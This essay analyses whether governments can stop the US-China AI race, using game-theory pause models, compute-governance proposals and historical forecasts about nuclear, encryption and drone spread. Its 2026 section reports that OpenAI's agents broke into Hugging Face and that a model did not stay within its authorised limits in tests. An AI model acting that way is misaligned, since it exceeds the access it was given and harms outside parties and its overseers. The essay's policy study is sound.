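The estimates are rough, and the evidence on distillation is thin. The estimates are also of little use for judging a long pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) very safe will take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks China would probably have to agree to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible,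 partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese companies are trying to keep up, and ChinaTalk reports that one distillation campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. But copying the best American products is a different aim from building superintelligence first. An American pause might change China's aims by making the lead look easier to win.

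American companies use the same argument about each other. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can also move its competitors towards safer practices. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing makes other companies race too. If so, the belief that rivals will not stop is partly self-fulfilling.

### When a mutual pause is stable

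In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to test whether self-interest must drive two states to race. Each state decides once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause development for a time to make it as safe as possible. Racing gives a state a better chance of building superintelligence first, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. The paper assumes that a state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk.

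A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. A state's expected payoff is therefore

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here p is the state's chance of winning, s is its chance of keeping control after winning, and r is the same chance for its rival. Both s and r are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

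Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1), and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win (0.1 on the paper's scale). Each then wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time. The formula gives these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
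|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they both paused. People usually describe this situation when they say that nobody can stop. When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other, so a pause lasts if each trusts the other to keep it. When C is 10, each state would pause even if the other raced. In this example, a mutual pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6, and a mutual race stops being stable at about 8.9.

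*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race assume superintelligence could defeat any army, but if it could, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. States would therefore race only if they expected others to, and inspections could give them enough confidence in one another to hold back.

A smaller prize, W, makes a mutual pause easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the cost, C, at which the pause becomes stable falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. A large lead can make a pause harder. If one state would win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the weaker state pauses only if C is above about 3.9. Below that, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up, which the paper calls "subversion". In this model, an American policy of widening the lead could make China less willing to pause.

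The result depends heavily on C, which nobody can measure, and governments act on their own estimates of it. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the American executive order on AI safety that they cite. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on expert surveys. The model assumes that a pause makes superintelligence safe, and leaves out inspections and domestic politics. Adding more countries would probably make a pause harder to keep.

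The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model still shows that rivalry alone does not force states to race. To race, they must also think that the harm from losing control would be small compared with the gain from winning, or expect the other side to race anyway.

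### Copying a model and building a better one

A trained AI model consists mainly of a large file of numbers, called its weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody can recall such a file after its release, and there is no reliable way to prove that every copy of a secret model is gone. Dally's claim is therefore strong for models that are already public. It closely resembles the forecast that nobody could contain encryption, which came true in the sense that encryption became widely available.

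The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the seven-month Chinese lag roughly indicates how far open models trail closed ones. Theft or distillation could narrow the gap. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

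Free copying does not produce better models. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. To stop new models, a government would have to watch a limited number of very large sites, but to stop people from using a model already public, it would have to watch almost everyone with a few good chips. Free copying therefore makes it very hard to undo a release, but it is much weaker evidence that governments could not prevent the next large training run.

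### What falling costs do to a limit on computing power

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Barnett collected estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If the rate stayed constant, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 100 after about six years at the slow rate, or less than two years at the fast one. Better chips would shorten both times.

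Using a model of a given quality has also become cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

These trends are the best argument that any fixed limit on computing power will eventually fail. The expectation of cheaper bombs also supported Kennedy's failed 1963 forecast, but no nuclear technology became cheaper nearly this fast. Lower costs help followers reach levels the leaders have already passed. The leaders spend what they save on larger models, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. The newest models also still depend on advanced chips, which are a chokepoint because a few factories make nearly all of them.

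A government could try to slow the decline in cost by restricting research. Barnett thinks this might work because relatively few people can advance the leading models, and governments could interview them regularly about their work. Such controls would be intrusive, and they would be much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

### Investors and armies

Demand for AI is very strong. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) calls optimism about AI the main driver of stock market gains over the past year, so a long halt could hurt many people who never use the technology. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, in the largest stock market listing in history. Strong demand also helped armed drones spread, as had been forecast.

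Short delays do not seem to frighten investors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent the day a delay in its training made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Investors may also have thought the delay was too short to matter.

Public opinion might help slow the race. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. However, the institute was campaigning for that position, and people who support it in a poll may not accept higher prices or lower pensions to achieve it.

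Military demand is harder to judge. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. But Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Some scholars doubt that it could defeat a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Governments may still race if they merely fear that a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

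### How governments could lose the ability to stop

*The Closing Window* argues that governments can still restrain AI but could lose the ability to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. His paper starts from a possible agreement between states:

- They ban training runs above a set amount of computing power.
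- They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.
- They restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computing power.
- They inspect each other's compliance.

People could go on using existing models under this plan, which would lower its economic cost. Barnett then lists 15 developments that would make the plan harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

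| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods become much more efficient, or a new approach replaces them; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Too many chips go untracked; chip production spreads; developers learn to train across many small sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries |
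| Possible | Developers cheat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Many of these developments make others worse. For example, untracked chips become more dangerous once a small number of them can train a powerful model. States' refusal to accept inspections is one of the reversible problems. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. In his view, the main obstacle today is political, which contradicts the claim that nobody could stop AI even if governments wanted to.

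Barnett argues that nobody can see the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. This is sensible advice if the measures are as cheap as he thinks. But his forecast is conditional and gives no date for the point of no return, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 working paper in which more than two dozen researchers propose that, for about ten years, factories stop making chips that can train new leading models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The plan relies on there being few chip suppliers, and would work only if those suppliers' governments agreed to it.

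### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused training or withheld a model several times in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had further safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

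Amodei first called for a slower pace that September. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

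These decisions weaken the claim that commercial demand always wins, since both companies accepted delays in a very competitive market. But a temporary pause by one company does not show that anyone can stop the race, because its competitors can continue and the company intends to resume. Six weeks is also short compared with a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already told investors about the delay in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it kept releasing products in the meantime.

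In late September the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This could eventually help build trust between them, but neither side promised to slow down. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit the pace of development. Nautilus reported in November that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

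None of these steps makes it harder to copy a model or stops training from getting cheaper. Amodei now wants Congress to make every leading American company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei says only a law can make all the companies wait.

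## What the past cases imply for the claims about AI

Nobody knows yet whether laws or treaties could hold back AI for long. The best evidence is how similar forecasts about other technologies turned out. The table compares six cases of spread and the superpower arms race with the two main claims about AI.

| Forecast | Predicted mechanism | Verdict | Chokepoint | Ease of detection | Demand | Cost of copying |
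|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 nuclear states (Kennedy, 1963) | Countries that can build the bomb will | Failed | Strong: enriched uranium and plutonium | High for tests, lower for hidden plants | Low in most countries, intense in a few | High |
| Strong encryption for anyone (May, 1988; Zimmermann, 1993) | Anyone can copy a program | Came true for availability | None for free software | Low | Weak at first, strong later | Almost nothing |
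| An internet nobody can censor (Barlow, 1996; Clinton, 2000) | Ideas copy freely and a modern economy needs openness | Failed for most users | Access providers and platforms | High for public posts | Low for foreign news, strong for music and social media | Almost nothing |
| Widespread chemical and biological weapons (1980s to 2008) | Cheap weapons attract poor states and terrorists | Failed | Weak | Fair for chemical stocks, poor for biological work | Low | Moderate |
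| Cloned babies (from 1997) | Some doctor will try | Failed | Weak: human eggs | Low before a birth | Very low | High, since most attempts fail |
| Armed drones in most armies (Horowitz, 2017) | Buyers want them and sellers compete | Came true so far | Weak: many suppliers | High once in use | Strong | Low for small drones, higher for large ones |
| A superpower arms race without end (1950–86) | Each side answers the other's weapons | Came true until 1986, then failed for numbers | None that one side could withhold | Poor until satellites, then good | Strong on both sides | High |
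| AI: ever more capable models | Rivals will not stop | Cannot be judged yet | Strong for now: advanced chips | Good for large data centres, poor for research | Very strong | High: a new training run |
| AI: wide use of existing models | Files copy freely | Came true for released models | None after release | Low | Very strong | Almost nothing |

### Which features go with containment

Weak demand is more consistently associated with containment than any other factor in the table. Few armies wanted poison gas, hardly any parents wanted a clone, and most governments could manage without nuclear weapons. Armed drones, by contrast, had eager buyers and spread. Encryption fits this pattern less well. Most people had no interest in it in the 1990s, but it still spread beyond American control because a few enthusiasts could copy it at almost no cost.

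Being easy to copy does not by itself make a technology's spread unstoppable. A banned news article is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but most readers get their news through companies that a government can punish. The effect of a strong physical chokepoint is hard to judge because, among the cases of spread, only nuclear weapons had one, and many other things also held countries back from building them. The importance of detection is also hard to judge, because a ban that nobody can check may look more successful than it is, as the ban on biological weapons did while the Soviet programme was growing.

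Six cases are too few to test four features. A feature assigned to the six by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the two technologies that escaped from the four that did not. With four such features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 12 percent. Hindsight could also bias the ratings, since it is easy to call demand strong once a technology has spread.

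AI has eager buyers, as armed drones did, and for now it has a chokepoint comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Few factories make the best chips, and Barnett points out that the chips' memory and the machines that print their circuits also come from a handful of suppliers. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. None of the six cases combined such strong demand with such a narrow chokepoint. The closest evidence comes from the few governments that badly wanted the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea eventually got it, while the United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection. China doesn't rely on that protection, so the United States can't threaten to withdraw it.

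### The argument from past failures

The case for doubting that AI is unstoppable has two premises:

- **Premise 1:** Forecasts that nobody could stop a dangerous technology have often failed.
- **Premise 2:** The claim that nobody can stop the AI race is a forecast of this kind.
- **Conclusion:** The claim deserves less confidence than its mechanism alone would suggest.

Four of the six forecasts of spread failed, which supports the first premise. But confident forecasts in the other direction have failed too. The Clinton administration expected Clipper to become a standard. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Theodore Modis, a critic of forecasts of endless exponential growth, expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent. American use has since reached about 92 percent. The record is therefore a reason to distrust confident forecasts about technology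 in general, including forecasts that governments will contain AI.

The second premise is plausible because the reasoning is similar. Healey inferred from a few countries that anyone able to build the bomb would do so, and people who call the AI race unstoppable often argue from the incentives to continue and look less closely at the reasons to stop. Fisher and Severini trace such thinking back more than a century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, wrongly predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

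In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said it was inevitable that technology would transform humanity, but that nobody could yet predict how. Ten years later he added that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to get it first, which is close to the present claim about rivals.

Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone certain of such a transformation carries a heavy burden of proof. That person would have to be sure that machines can be truly intelligent, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that progress will stay exponential. However, the claim that nobody can stop the race assumes much less, because companies could race for decades towards something they never manage to build.

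The conclusion also holds only if today's forecasters have no better evidence than their predecessors had. The American intelligence agencies did well in 1963 because they examined each country's reasons for and against building the bomb. An AI forecast based on an equally careful study of what the American and Chinese governments want would deserve more confidence than a general claim that the technology's spread is unstoppable.

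### A base rate that depends on how one counts

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to turn the six cases of spread into a probability. If s of n past cases went uncontained, the estimated chance for the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts out treating every possible rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary case of each kind. "Uncontained" here means that the technology spread roughly as forecast despite efforts to hold it back. On the main count this applies to encryption and armed drones, so the estimate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. A looser definition moves other cases across:

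| Which cases count as uncontained | Number | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Drones only, because most people went without strong encryption for many years | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| Encryption and drones | 2 of 6 | 37.5% |
| Also nuclear weapons, because six more countries have built them since Kennedy spoke | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Also internet content, because determined users can still reach it | 4 of 6 | 62.5% |
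| Also chemical and biological weapons, because some governments went on making and using them | 5 of 6 | 75% |

The difference between 37.5 and 62.5 percent comes entirely from two questions of judgment rather than fact: whether nine nuclear states are too many, and whether censorship fails if a minority gets past it.

Both figures are also very uncertain. Under the rule's own assumptions, the 90 percent range for the true rate is about 13 to 66 percent if two of the six cases were uncontained, and about 34 to 87 percent if four were. Even those ranges are too narrow, because the rule treats the cases as independent draws from the same pool, when some of the same governments and treaties shaped several of them.

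Evidence about AI itself should move the base rate. If that evidence is three times as likely when the race is unstoppable as when it can be stopped, a starting estimate of 37.5 percent rises to 64 percent, and one of 62.5 percent rises to 83 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a likelihood ratio of about 32 from the lower estimate, or 11 from the higher one, instead of three. The strong demand and the narrow American lead favour the claim that nobody can stop. But the chip chokepoint and the possibility of a stable mutual pause count against it, so it is hard to see how the combined evidence could reach a ratio of 11.

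### "These are only the cases people remember"

This objection is correct, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Correct forecasts are less interesting to retell, so a list of famous forecasts probably includes too many that failed.

Technologies that nobody built are even easier to forget. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than abandoned projects. Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". In a later comment, Maas says his list of delayed or abandoned technologies has about 160 candidates.

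A list that includes only cases of restraint cannot supply a base rate, and many of the 160 cases still need checking. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' batteries were also poor. He acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether people gave up a technology because they feared it, because it cost too much or because they thought it would never work.

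In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists nuclear energy, gene drives, geoengineering and much medical research as technologies that people slowed even though they were valuable. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She infers that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought".

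Nuclear energy is a good example because demand for electricity is strong. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Safety rules explain only part of the gap, since electricity use also grew more slowly than expected.

Some of Grace's other evidence is weaker. Nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria, but that was neglect rather than restraint. Her cases are also mostly about delay, so they are good evidence that people can slow a profitable technology but much weaker evidence that they can stop one when a rival country wants it for its army.

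### "Encryption and armed drones did spread"

AI models that anyone can already download are as hard to recall as copies of the encryption program PGP. The spread of new models is easier to control as long as they need thousands of advanced chips.

Governments that try to control those chips could repeat a mistake made with drones. The missile rules failed partly because they limited payload weight, which was the wrong thing to limit. A limit on the computing power used in training could go wrong too, because governments would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient.

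Developers could also split a training run among many small sites, each within the rules, much as China advertised drones with payloads just under 500 kilograms. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run would produce. He admits that skilled opponents might evade the traffic check.

### "Nuclear restraint took decades and still allowed nine states"

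Kennedy's number was far too high, but restraint was slow and incomplete. The NPT came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as quickly as it has in recent years, governments will not have 25 years to agree on rules for AI.

The United States and China might not reach an early agreement on AI even if they tried. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international body that would control nuclear materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to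 the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that Washington and Beijing will reach a similar agreement on AI until both see a benefit in restraint. An American proposal that preserved the American lead would probably fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith also expects restraint to be hard to sustain for decades. Many countries could eventually build dangerous AI, new leaders can pull out of agreements, and research on better algorithms is hard to police. But he thinks even a few years of restraint could be valuable. He roughly estimates that delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

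Although the nuclear record is poor evidence that anyone could stop AI for good, it is good evidence against the stronger claim that effort makes no difference. Grace thinks people worried about AI often go from believing it can't be stopped forever to treating a temporary delay as worthless.

### "A single holder might be enough for catastrophe"

If one AI system that nobody controls could cause a global disaster, limiting such systems to nine holders would be a failure. By this standard, five of the six cases count as uncontained, since only human cloning has apparently never happened, and the estimate rises to 75 percent.

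The objection also changes who has to hold back. To prevent the first such system, it is enough to restrain the developers who could build it, and there are currently few of them. If three developers each have a 95 percent chance of holding back, and their choices are independent, all three do so about 86 percent of the time. With ten developers, the figure drops to about 60 percent. Falling costs are dangerous even if the leading developers behave well, because they increase the number of developers who must all hold back.

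Some ways of cheating would be hard to catch. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave few records, that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be easier to check than what the chips are computing, but everyone would lose the services that run on them.

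Secrecy would not reliably protect a country that built such a system first. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its tight security. Ord concludes that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak too and rivals would stay close. The leading country therefore could not count on much time to make its system safe.

### "AI is a race between leaders, so Kennedy is the wrong comparison"

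The superpower race is the better comparison for claims about the United States and China, but it is only one case. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next such race is unstoppable at 67 percent if this one counts as unstoppable because it ran until 1986, and at 33 percent if it counts as stoppable because it then reversed.

The reversal is also less reassuring for AI than it sounds. Each superpower already had thousands of warheads by 1980, so another thousand changed little, and the two sides could stop late without adding much danger. If the danger from AI comes when it first reaches some level of ability, a reversal after 36 years may come too late.

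Most scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. One model she describes, by Stafford and colleagues, combines nuclear rivalry with the race for a patent. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety work can backfire by encouraging them to release immature systems sooner.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each side sometimes does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an example. Suppose a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points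 to the risk, and winning may not be worth that.

In a stag hunt, one side's belief that the other will race can start the race. Fisher and Severini make the same point about companies and states that think human-level AI is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences even if it is wrong. Leach suggests, for example, that assuming AI's advance is inevitable makes a lawmaker's job easier. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* points out that AI companies also have an interest in spreading the belief, because they earn their money from people adopting AI.

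Forecasts can influence what governments do, which complicates the argument from past failures. Kennedy's warning may have encouraged governments to resist the spread of nuclear weapons, but the claim that rivals will never stop developing AI encourages them to race. Belief in that claim could make it more likely to come true than the base rate suggests. Carlsmith adds, however, that a government that does not take the danger seriously would rush ahead whatever it expected its rivals to do.

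### "AI is too different for any comparison"

The critics in Hatz's review argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware developed by governments, while AI is general-purpose software developed by private companies. AI also changes faster and is harder to detect, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 made clear what nuclear weapons could do.

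Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it doesn't justify the base rate. Using past cases to estimate a probability means assuming that AI resembles them in whatever decided their outcomes, so the critics' objection is much stronger against that use. Hatz also notes that nuclear history happened only once, and nobody can rerun it to see which policies mattered.

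Still, critics can misuse the point by ruling out every case that doesn't fit their view. *No True Scotland*, an essay on what history can teach about technology, warns that this makes a theory impossible to refute. It calls the quarrel over whether AI is like electricity, social media or nuclear weapons "reference class tennis", and recommends considering more cases and weighing each one. Those cases would also have to include all the technologies that spread, as most useful inventions did.

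Maas thinks restraint is less likely with AI than it was with the technologies that people gave up. In Verfassungsblog, he listed features that seem to have helped restraint in the past: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with nothing profitable to sell on the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He judged all of these to be weak or absent in AI. Public concern has since grown, but the other two are still missing. Several companies in two rival countries are building the most capable models, and each new model earns money that helps pay for the next.
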